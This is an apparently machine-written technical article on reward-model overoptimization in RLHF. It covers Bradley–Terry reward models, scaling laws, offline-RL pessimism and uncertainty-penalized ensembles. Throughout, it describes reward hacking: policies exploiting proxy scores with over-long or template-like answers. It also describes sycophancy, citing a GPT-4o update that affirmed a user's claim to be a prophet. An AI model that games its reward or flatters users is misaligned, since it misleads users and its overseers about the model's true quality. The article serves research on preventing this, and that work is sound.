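# Penalizing uncertain rewards to limit how far a language model is optimized

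## Reward models and the limits of their validity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences from annotators and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It stands in for the annotators, who could never judge every response that training produces.

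A reward model is only an approximation, and the last step of training searches for responses that it scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. One remedy is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers a response's reward when the reward model has little basis for its score. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Most developers instead penalize distance from the model that training began with.

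### Fitting scores to comparisons

Preferences usually arrive as pairs. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects such choices to numerical scores r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

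where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Developers build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. They then train the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the data, where y_c is the response the annotator chose and y_r is the one they rejected. Lambert notes that most developers make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

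The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. The fit also constrains the network only through the responses in the data. For any other response, the network still returns a score, with no indication that it is an extrapolation.

### Training a policy against the scores

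The language model being trained is called the policy, π. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this training.

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimize against a reward model, samples n responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the standard algorithm at the time. PPO repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and makes a small update that raises the probability of the better-scoring ones.

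Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still combine the reward with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that π itself produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when π often produces responses that π_ref would almost never produce. The policy then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref).

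This objective has an exact solution, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

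The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference policy. When β is high, the policy stays close to the reference. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response that the reference policy can produce. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), regardless of how well founded that point is.

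*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms (2026)* gives a small example of how this can make a rare error more likely. The reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A spurious component raises the third response's reward above the other two, although reward and quality still correlate positively over the reference policy's outputs. Initially, the odds of the worst response against the best are 1 to 24.5. Since log 24.5 is about 3.2, the worst response becomes more probable than the best once β falls below roughly a third of the reward gap between them.

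Best-of-n has no β, but its KL divergence from the policy it samples from is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so the choice of n limits how far it can move from that policy.

### Where the scores hold

Developers normally collect comparisons of responses from the reference policy or a closely related model, and they test the reward model on comparisons held out from the same collection. Good performance on this test is evidence that the scores are accurate for similar responses. The reward model's *validated region* is the set of prompts and responses on which its scores have been shown to match true quality.

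Optimization moves the policy away from the reference policy's typical responses because it raises the probability of any response that scores well, however rare it was. Some of these responses are excellent and others are scored too high, but the optimizer uses only the score, so it can't distinguish them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, even past the point where extra length improves the answer. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

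Held-out accuracy does not show where a reward model stops being reliable, because it is an average over all test pairs. A kind of response that the reference policy produces 2% of the time appears in only about 4% of random pairs. The reward model could misjudge every one of those pairs and lose at most four points of accuracy. Such a loss is easy to overlook when validation accuracy is only 60% to 75%, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

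### Overoptimization

A policy is overoptimized when further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does improve at its objective, but the objective no longer matches what people wanted. He connects the problem to the sycophancy of a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model affirmed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet.

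Measuring the effect requires a measure of true quality, and human labels are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgments. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response in each pair with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and used the gold model only to evaluate the results. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

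The researchers also found simple formulas for the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, with the constants a and b fitted separately for each method. Under best-of-n, the gold score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b), and stronger selection beyond that point makes the output worse. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more preference data also reduced the damage. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they went on to n = 60,000.

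Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy scores cannot by itself explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy score is the true reward X plus such noise Z, and X is also normally distributed, the expected true reward rises with the proxy score at a slope of Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). Choosing a response with a higher score therefore still raises the expected true reward, though by less than the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues therefore expected most of the decline to come from responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where scores track quality less closely. They inferred this from the shape of the curves, which noise with a different distribution could also bend. Comparison with the gold model also cannot reveal cases where human labels fail to reflect what people want.

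Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task (2026)* gives the counterexample of a reward model that overrates every response by the same constant. It ranks responses exactly as the true reward would, so best-of-n selection with it does no systematic harm. Errors do damage when they favour the responses that optimization selects for.

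The problem persists in models newer than those of 2022. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions. The reward came from a cheap language model, gpt-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria and returned the weighted share it met. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, claude-sonnet-4-6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

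This reward is not a Bradley–Terry model, so the experiment extends the 2022 finding rather than repeating it. The stronger judge can also make mistakes. A constant bias could not make one curve fall while the other rises, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors that change with the policy could. They cite the late policy's increasingly template-like answers as further evidence that the decline is real.

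How far a policy can safely move depends on the preference data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as √log M. In their theoretical model, where true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

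σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The part with K has a short proof. For any t > 0 the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives σ√(2K). The part with M reflects the fact that M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses.

The two limits meet when K is about log(pM), and a policy that moves further has gone beyond what its data can support. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this value of K by only log 2, about 0.7. The slow growth is better established than the exact formula, because for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted the measurements almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

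### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels would reduce it. For example, a reward model trained only on short and medium-length answers gives an uncertain score to a very long one. Training it on annotators' comparisons of a few thousand very long answers would remove most of that uncertainty.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise in the labels, and more data would not remove it. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. If half the annotators prefer a funny wedding toast and half prefer a sincere one, another thousand labels would give a more precise estimate of the split but would not resolve it.

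A single reward score doesn't show whether annotators disagreed or the reward model lacked relevant training data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, whether annotators divided evenly over many such pairs or the training data contained nothing like them. Hahami and colleagues point out that an ordinary scalar reward model therefore provides no measure of uncertainty, and that a penalty is useful only if its estimate tracks epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge. A penalty that also reacted to disagreement would lower the reward for wedding toasts, even though the reward model may be as well informed about them as it can be. Developers have to estimate epistemic uncertainty another way, such as from the spread of scores among several reward models.

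The KL penalty neither needs nor uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Its coefficient β penalizes a given divergence equally whether the policy moves toward responses that the reward model scores reliably or toward responses on which nobody has checked it. Can a penalty that varies with this uncertainty better identify where the reward model's validation ends than one that depends only on divergence?

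## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem with actions instead of responses. It learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or robot logs, in which some actions appear thousands of times and others hardly at all. Pessimism means choosing actions based on a low estimate of their value, usually the average minus a margin that grows as data become scarcer. The theory specifies how large the margin must be and how much the learner can still lose.

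### Why a fixed dataset favours overestimated actions

Suppose a learner estimates each action's value by its average recorded reward and takes the action with the highest average. Each average may be unbiased on its own, but the highest one tends to be too high, because an upward error makes an action more likely to be chosen. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a spurious correlation, since the same data determine both the errors and the choice. In the paper's illustration, every reward has normal noise with standard deviation 1, so an average over N trials has a typical error of 1/√N. If 100 actions all have a true value of zero and each has been tried once, the highest average will be about 2.5. When trial counts differ, the chosen action tends to be one with few trials.

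An agent that can act in the world corrects such mistakes by trying the overrated action, getting a poor reward and lowering its estimate. An offline learner never gets this correction, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In tasks with several steps, the mistake also spreads. Many methods learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. They train it toward targets of the form r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next recorded state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The learner's current policy chooses a′, which may be an action that isn't in the record. An overestimate at s′ then raises the estimates for the states that lead to it.

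### The lower confidence bound

Suppose a dataset of rewards between 0 and 1 contains 1,000 trials of action A, with a mean of 0.60, and two trials of action B, both successes, with a mean of 1.00. B actually succeeds only half the time, so its true mean is 0.50, and it had a one-in-four chance of succeeding in both trials. A learner that picks the action with the higher observed mean chooses B and gets an average reward of 0.50, when A would have given it about 0.60.

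Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 lies within

b = √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true mean. The *lower confidence bound* is the average minus b. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05):

| Action | Trials | Mean | Width b | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.043 | 0.557 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.960 | 0.040 |

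A pessimistic learner compares 0.557 with 0.040 and chooses A. This protection matters more as the number of options grows. With 20 actions like B in the record, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one has a perfect average.

A short argument limits what this rule can lose. Write μ_i for the true value of action i, m_i for its recorded mean and b_i for its width, and suppose every true value lies within its interval. Let j be the action with the highest lower bound and a* the action that is truly best. Then

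μ_j ≥ m_j − b_j ≥ m_{a*} − b_{a*} ≥ μ_{a*} − 2b_{a*}.

The outer steps use the intervals for j and a*, and the middle step holds because j has the highest lower bound. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe the inequality as folklore. The inequality limits the loss to twice the width of the best action. In the example, this limit is 0.086, and B's much larger width does not affect it. If B had been the best action, with a true value of 0.95, the learner would still have taken A and lost 0.35, and the limit would have been 1.92, which is too large to guarantee anything.

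### A guarantee for sequences of decisions

Jin and colleagues extended this reasoning to tasks of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a dataset of K recorded trajectories. Let V_{h+1} be the learner's estimate of the value of each state at step h + 1. The correct value of taking action a in state s at step h is then the expected reward plus the expected V_{h+1} of the next state. Call it T_h(s, a), and call the learner's estimate of it from the data T̂_h(s, a). The functions Γ_h form a *ξ-uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the collection of the data,

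|T̂_h(s, a) − T_h(s, a)| ≤ Γ_h(s, a) for all s, a and h at once.

Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step. At each step the learner

1. computes T̂_h(s, a) − Γ_h(s, a) for every state and action,
2. cuts the result to the range that the remaining rewards allow, from 0 to H − h + 1,
3. picks the action with the highest result in each state, and
4. uses that result as V_h when it moves to the step before.

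If Γ is a valid quantifier, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_{π*}[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where V* is the value of the best policy π* and the expectation runs over the states and actions that π* itself would visit. With one step and one state this is the two-action bound again.

The proof divides the lost value into three parts: estimation error along the learned policy's path, estimation error along the best policy's path, and any failure to maximize the estimates. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value removes the third part. Subtracting Γ ensures that no estimate is too high, so error along the learned policy's path can't add to the loss, and only the uncertainty along the best policy's path remains.

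Jin and colleagues then construct Γ for the linear case, in which a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries determines expected rewards and transitions linearly. They fit the estimates by regularized least squares and set

Γ_h(s, a) = κ √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a)), with Λ_h = I + Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the recorded state-action pairs at step h and κ is proportional to dH√log(2dHK/ξ). The matrix Λ_h records how much evidence the data hold in each direction of feature space. The square root is small for combinations of features that occur often in the data and large for combinations that rarely occur. If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, it becomes 1/√(N + 1) for a pair recorded N times, much like the Hoeffding width. When the data cover the best policy's path well enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from a logarithmic factor.

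The guarantee therefore requires data only on good behaviour. A hospital's records could support a good treatment policy without containing every bad treatment, since pessimism keeps the learner away from treatments that rarely appear in the records. Older analyses required much broader data. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, contrast uniform coverage with single-policy coverage. Uniform coverage requires data on every state-action pair that any policy could reach, while single-policy coverage requires only the pairs that one optimal policy visits. They call single-policy coverage arguably the weakest assumption that still allows accurate learning. Pessimism cannot replace this coverage. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when the data miss part of the target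 policy's path altogether, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

The guarantee also requires Γ to be large enough at every state-action pair, including those with no data. If the learner had computed a width of 0.30 for B instead of 0.960, B's lower bound would be 0.70, above A's 0.557, and the learner would take B. Because the learner picks the action with the highest penalized value, one understated width among thousands of correct ones can determine which action it takes. A width that is too large does less harm. The guarantee still holds but becomes weaker, and the learner may pass over good actions.

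A larger multiplier on the penalty does not always help. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a multiplier that grows without limit. The reward ceases to matter and the policy minimizes estimated uncertainty, which leads it to wherever the estimate is wrongly low. If an estimator gave B a width of 0.02 and A a width of 0.043, each increase in the multiplier would make B more attractive relative to A. Their alternative, deep-SPIBB, uses uncertainty to limit how far the learned policy may depart from the one that collected the data, so the strictest setting returns the data-collecting policy. On two small control tasks and Atari games, deep-SPIBB consistently outperformed penalties built from the same imperfect uncertainty estimates.

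### Explicit penalties in practice

Neural networks come with no valid quantifier, so practical methods substitute an estimate. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then train the policy on simulated experience. They replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an upper bound on the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. With rewards of at most r_max, the choice λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) makes the policy's return in the penalized simulation a lower bound on its true return. Training then maximizes something that the real system is sure to deliver. The policy may still enter poorly covered states if the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

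The theory assumes that u is an upper bound on the learned model's error, but the implementation does not provide one. Yu and colleagues estimated u from the variance their networks predicted. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies this estimate as aleatoric, meaning that it reflects predicted noise in the outcome, whereas the theorem concerns error in the model. Later researchers instead tried estimates based on disagreement between networks. In 2025, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* trained policies for real robots by combining PPO with a version of the penalty that targets epistemic uncertainty.

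Other methods skip the simulator and penalize values directly. In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) train several Q-functions from different starting weights and use the standard deviation of their outputs, U(s, a), as the uncertainty. The outputs tend to differ more where data are scarce. Each Q-function's training target subtracts a multiple of U(s′, a′) from the value of the next action. Under the linear assumptions above, Bai and colleagues show that U estimates the square-root term in Jin and colleagues' Γ, up to a constant. This result is the main theoretical reason to treat ensemble disagreement as a confidence width, and it relies on known features and a Bayesian model of the weights.

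With neural networks, penalizing the targets of recorded actions was not enough, because the Q-functions still took unreasonable values on actions outside the data. Bai and colleagues therefore sampled actions from the current policy at recorded states and trained each Q-function to lower its own estimates for those actions in proportion to the uncertainty U. They used a strong penalty early, when the uncertainty estimates were poor, and weakened it as training went on.

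### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, obtains pessimism without estimating uncertainty. It adds a term to the usual squared error that lowers Q-values for actions the current policy π favours and raises them for actions in the data. Write π_D for the policy that collected the data and T for the usual target. In each state, the learner minimizes

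α(E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_{π_D}[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_{π_D}[(Q(s, a) − T(s, a))²].

If the learner can set every Q-value separately, the minimum follows from setting the derivative for each action to zero:

α(π(a|s) − π_D(a|s)) + π_D(a|s)(Q(s, a) − T(s, a)) = 0,

and therefore

Q(s, a) = T(s, a) − α(π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1).

The ratio of policy to data probability, minus one, takes the place of an uncertainty estimate, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues observe. It is large for actions that the policy takes much more often than the data policy did. For actions that the policy takes less often it is negative, so CQL raises their values. Averaging it over the policy's own actions gives

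Σ_a π(π/π_D − 1) = Σ_a π²/π_D − 1 = Σ_a (π − π_D)²/π_D.

The last expression is the Pearson chi-squared divergence of π from π_D. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this divergence as the gap between CQL's value estimate and the true value when there is no approximation error. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so CQL underestimates the policy's average value even though it overestimates some individual actions.

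CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the trials, not on the number of trials as a confidence width does. In the two-action record, the data policy took B in 2 of 1,002 trials, so a policy that always takes B incurs a penalty of 500α, and one that always takes A incurs 0.002α. CQL therefore avoids B, as the lower confidence bound does. If the record were a thousand times larger, with 2,000 trials of B and a million of A, B's Hoeffding width would fall from 0.960 to 0.030, but its CQL penalty would still be 500α. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for a valid lower bound falls as data accumulate. With a single α, however, CQL still penalizes two equally rare actions equally, even if one is well understood and the other is unknown. In this respect CQL resembles the KL penalty, since both penalize departure from an earlier policy.

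Kumar and colleagues often obtained final returns two to five times as high as those of earlier methods, especially when the data mixed several kinds of behaviour. An earlier form of the penalty lowered Q-values without raising those of recorded actions. It guaranteed a lower bound on the true Q-value of every action, but according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) it tended to be too conservative. With neural networks, changing one Q-value also changes others, so the formula above describes CQL's behaviour only approximately.

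### Separate ensemble members

An ensemble can fail to be pessimistic even when its members disagree. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares two ways of training an ensemble of Q-functions. The common way trains all members toward one shared target, computed from the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. The other gives each member its own target and subtracts the standard deviation only when training the policy. In very wide networks, shared targets turn each step's uncertainty into a positive number and then pass it back through a matrix that can contain negative entries, so the total penalty can be negative and act as a bonus. This happened for at least one state-action pair in 221 of 1,000 simulations of a small artificial problem. Separate targets pass the members' differences back before computing the standard deviation, so the penalty cannot be negative.

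The difference also appeared on benchmarks. In one group of tasks, a simulated ant must learn to cross a maze from recordings of undirected walks. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 members. Ensembles with separate targets, whose training code differed by two lines, scored 46.8 with 4 members and 72.6 with 64 on one of the largest mazes. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6.

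A reward model scores a whole response at once and learns from comparisons, so it has no future-value targets to share. Two of the other findings could apply to reward models. First, ensembles whose members shared most of one network were unreliable on the mazes and failed at most settings, although they were much faster. With 64 outputs, a shared network ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single network, while 64 separate networks ran at 0.11 times. Second, ensembles needed an added CQL-style term when the data contained only a narrow range of behaviour, such as expert demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that without examples of worse actions, the members have no basis for predicting the value of unfamiliar ones.

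The members were "independent" only in a limited sense. They had separate networks and targets, but they shared the same architecture and training data and differed only in their starting weights. The experiments don't rule out a mistake that the data cause in all of them.

### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Xiao and colleagues question whether theory favours pessimism. They study a learner that takes the action with the highest m_i + w/√n_i, where n_i is the number of trials of action i. A negative w makes the learner pessimistic, a positive w optimistic, and w = 0 greedy. They prove that every w in a moderate range around zero is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, which means no method has a much smaller worst-case loss. The worst case depends mainly on the least-tried action. For any set of trial counts, there is one problem in which a barely tried action is best and another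 in which it is poor, and the two are hard to distinguish from the data. They also show that no method comes close to the best achievable loss on every problem.

This conflicts less than it seems with Jin and colleagues, whose bound varies with how well the data cover the best policy. The useful comparison is between kinds of dataset. By Xiao and colleagues' bounds, a pessimistic learner does well if at least one good action has many trials. An optimistic learner does well if there is a good action and every worse action has many trials, and a greedy learner needs many trials of both. To compare how often these conditions hold, Xiao and colleagues choose m of k actions at random, give them unlimited trials and leave one trial for each of the rest. The pessimistic bound is then tighter than the optimistic one with probability at least

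1 − m!(k − m)!/k!,

which is one half for two actions and 99.6% for ten actions of which five are well tried. The same argument favours pessimism over greed. In simulations of actual losses, the pessimistic rule was best on a share of problems that approached 100% as k grew.

Preference data plausibly resemble the favourable case. The number of possible responses is vast, but a competent reference policy usually supplies some good ones for annotators to compare. Pessimism hurts performance more if the best responses are unlike any that annotators have seen.

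A Bayesian argument favours greedy choices when the prior is known. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares greedy and pessimistic choices over many simulated problems drawn from a known prior and finds that greedy choices do better on average. The greedy learner maximizes an estimate that already takes the prior into account. In the two-action example, a prior worth ten successes and ten failures lowers B's estimate to 12/22, or 0.55, while A's stays at 0.60, so the learner takes A without any penalty. With a flat prior, worth one success and one failure, B's estimate is 0.75 and the learner takes B. That would be the better choice on average if true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The case for a separate penalty is strongest when the right prior is unknown, and developers have no established prior for how a reward model's errors are distributed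 over unusual responses.

### From recorded actions to preferences

Generating text is a sequential decision problem with known dynamics. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current text plus that token. The error in predicting the next state, which Yu and colleagues penalize, is therefore zero, and only the reward is uncertain. If we treat the complete response y as a single action, the guarantee for sequences bounds the loss by 2E_{π*}[Γ(x, y)], averaged over prompts x. The dynamics are not known in conversations and tool use, because nobody knows in advance what a user will say or an outside program will return.

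Preference labels give information about differences between rewards, so the uncertainty that matters is also that of a difference. Suppose the reward is linear in known features, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), and let z be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section, which measures how firmly the data determine θ, is

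Λ = Σ σ(θᵀz)(1 − σ(θᵀz)) zzᵀ.

The uncertainty of response y relative to some baseline response y₀ is then proportional to √(vᵀΛ⁻¹v), where v = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y₀) and a small multiple of the identity keeps Λ invertible. This is the earlier feature-covariance term, with differences between responses in place of single actions. If annotators only ever compared responses of similar length, the data contain little information about the effect of length, however many comparisons there are. Comparisons between responses with similar scores are the most informative, because the weight σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 for equal scores and 0.045 when one response leads by three points. Responses that divide annotators evenly can therefore have low uncertainty of this kind once there are enough labels, as the wedding toast example required.

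*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the standard method in this setting, fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and then choosing the highest-scoring response, can fail. A pessimistic version of the same estimate reaches a nearly optimal rate if the comparisons cover good responses.

Researchers have since applied pessimism to language-model training. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) traces one form of reward hacking to incomplete coverage in preference data and shows that, for several methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, staying close to the initial model is not pessimistic enough to prevent it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic, then trains a policy against it using PPO without a KL penalty. The policy ended up far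 from the reference policy but was still of high quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimistic selection improves on ordinary best-of-n in a mathematical model that the paper describes as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic account of language.

Unlike in most offline learning, the policy in RLHF can produce new responses during training. For each one, the reward model returns a score and an uncertainty estimator returns a width. The learner can therefore apply the penalty to the responses the policy now produces, without the artificial sampling that Bai and colleagues needed. But no annotator labels these responses while training runs, so an inflated score with a small width goes uncorrected. Developers can pause training to collect new comparisons, which resembles the setting between offline and online learning that Yin and colleagues review, where the learner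 gathers new data in a few rounds.

A learner can keep several candidate reward models and optimize against the least favourable one, instead of subtracting a width from a single reward estimate. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) takes this approach and connects it to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. The protection this approach gives depends on the candidates including a good approximation of the true reward, just as the lower confidence bound depends on widths that are large enough. If every candidate overrates the same response, even its lowest score is too high.

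## Combining several reward models into one cautious score

The most common way to get several candidate rewards is to train an *ensemble*, a set of reward models for the same task, and treat the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls this the predominant approach for reward models in RLHF. As with ensembles of Q-functions, the members should disagree most where data are scarce. The procedure has five steps:

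1. Train K reward models that differ in random seed, training data or base model.
2. Put their scores on a common scale.
3. Sample responses from the policy and score each one with all K models.
4. Combine the K scores into one number, usually one that falls when they disagree.
5. Use that number as the reward in PPO or best-of-n, with or without a KL penalty.

The simplest way to make the reward models differ is to change only the random seed. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained network, so the models differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Each model was trained on the full dataset because reward models trained on less data performed worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) instead varied the data. Each of its three reward models, built on the small open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on a bootstrap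 sample, which is drawn from the original dataset with replacement. A bootstrap sample as large as the original leaves out about 37% of the comparisons.

Varying the base model takes far more compute. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five different seeds at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than those that shared it.

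### The arbitrary constant in each prompt

Suppose five reward models score two responses, A and B, to the same prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Three of the reward models score B about two points higher than A, and the other two score A slightly higher. A cautious developer might compare the lowest scores, 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, and choose A.

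That comparison assumes that a score of 1 indicates the same quality from every member. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model's scores for prompt x can all be shifted by any constant C(x). With a single reward model, this constant changes neither the optimal policy nor the choice among n samples. But in an ensemble, each member has its own constant C_k(x).

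Adding 3 to the scores that members 4 and 5 give to A and B leaves every member's preference between the two unchanged. A's lowest score is still 0.9, but B's is now 2.8, so B now has the higher minimum. The median can also change which response ranks higher. In the original table the medians are 1.0 for A and 2.8 for B, but lowering both of member 1's scores by 5 and raising both of member 2's by 5 changes them to 1.0 and 0.3. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the minimum and median are meaningless unless the constants are fixed. The variance also depends on the constants. Adding 3 to the scores from members 4 and 5 raises A's variance from 0.004 to 2.16 and lowers B's from 1.83 to 0.03. The constants shift both means equally, so B's mean stays 0.9 higher than A's.

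To fix the constants, Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training loss, which for each pair becomes

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) + η (r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))²,

where y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one and η is a small positive number. Adding C to both scores leaves the first term alone and changes the second to η(s + 2C)², where s is the original sum. Averaged over all the pairs for a prompt, this is smallest when C is minus half the average sum, which makes the average score of that prompt's training responses zero. The extra term need not distort the preferences, because scores of +1 and −1 add up to zero and still differ by two points. On new prompts, the network has to infer the zero point from similar prompts, so some mismatch between members can remain. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary agrees with its source,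 have no free constant and need no correction.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead centres the scores after training. It takes each member's score, subtracts that member's average score for other recorded responses to the same prompt, and then takes the minimum over members.

The choice of zero point affects which response a cautious rule selects. Suppose scores are measured relative to response A. Then every member gives A a score of 0, B's lowest score is −0.8, and the minimum rule selects A. If scores are measured relative to B instead, A's lowest score is −2.3 and the rule selects B. Uncertainty about the difference counts against whichever response is not the baseline. Centring scores on the training responses therefore selects for responses that all members rate well compared with the training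 data, which is close to the aim of pessimism in offline learning.

Ensemble members can also differ in how widely their scores spread, because some reward models fit the same labels more confidently than others. To correct for this, developers can divide each member's scores by their standard deviation over a shared set of responses. Subtracting each member's overall average as well removes any constant offset in its scores, but not offsets that vary by prompt.

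### Four ways to combine the scores

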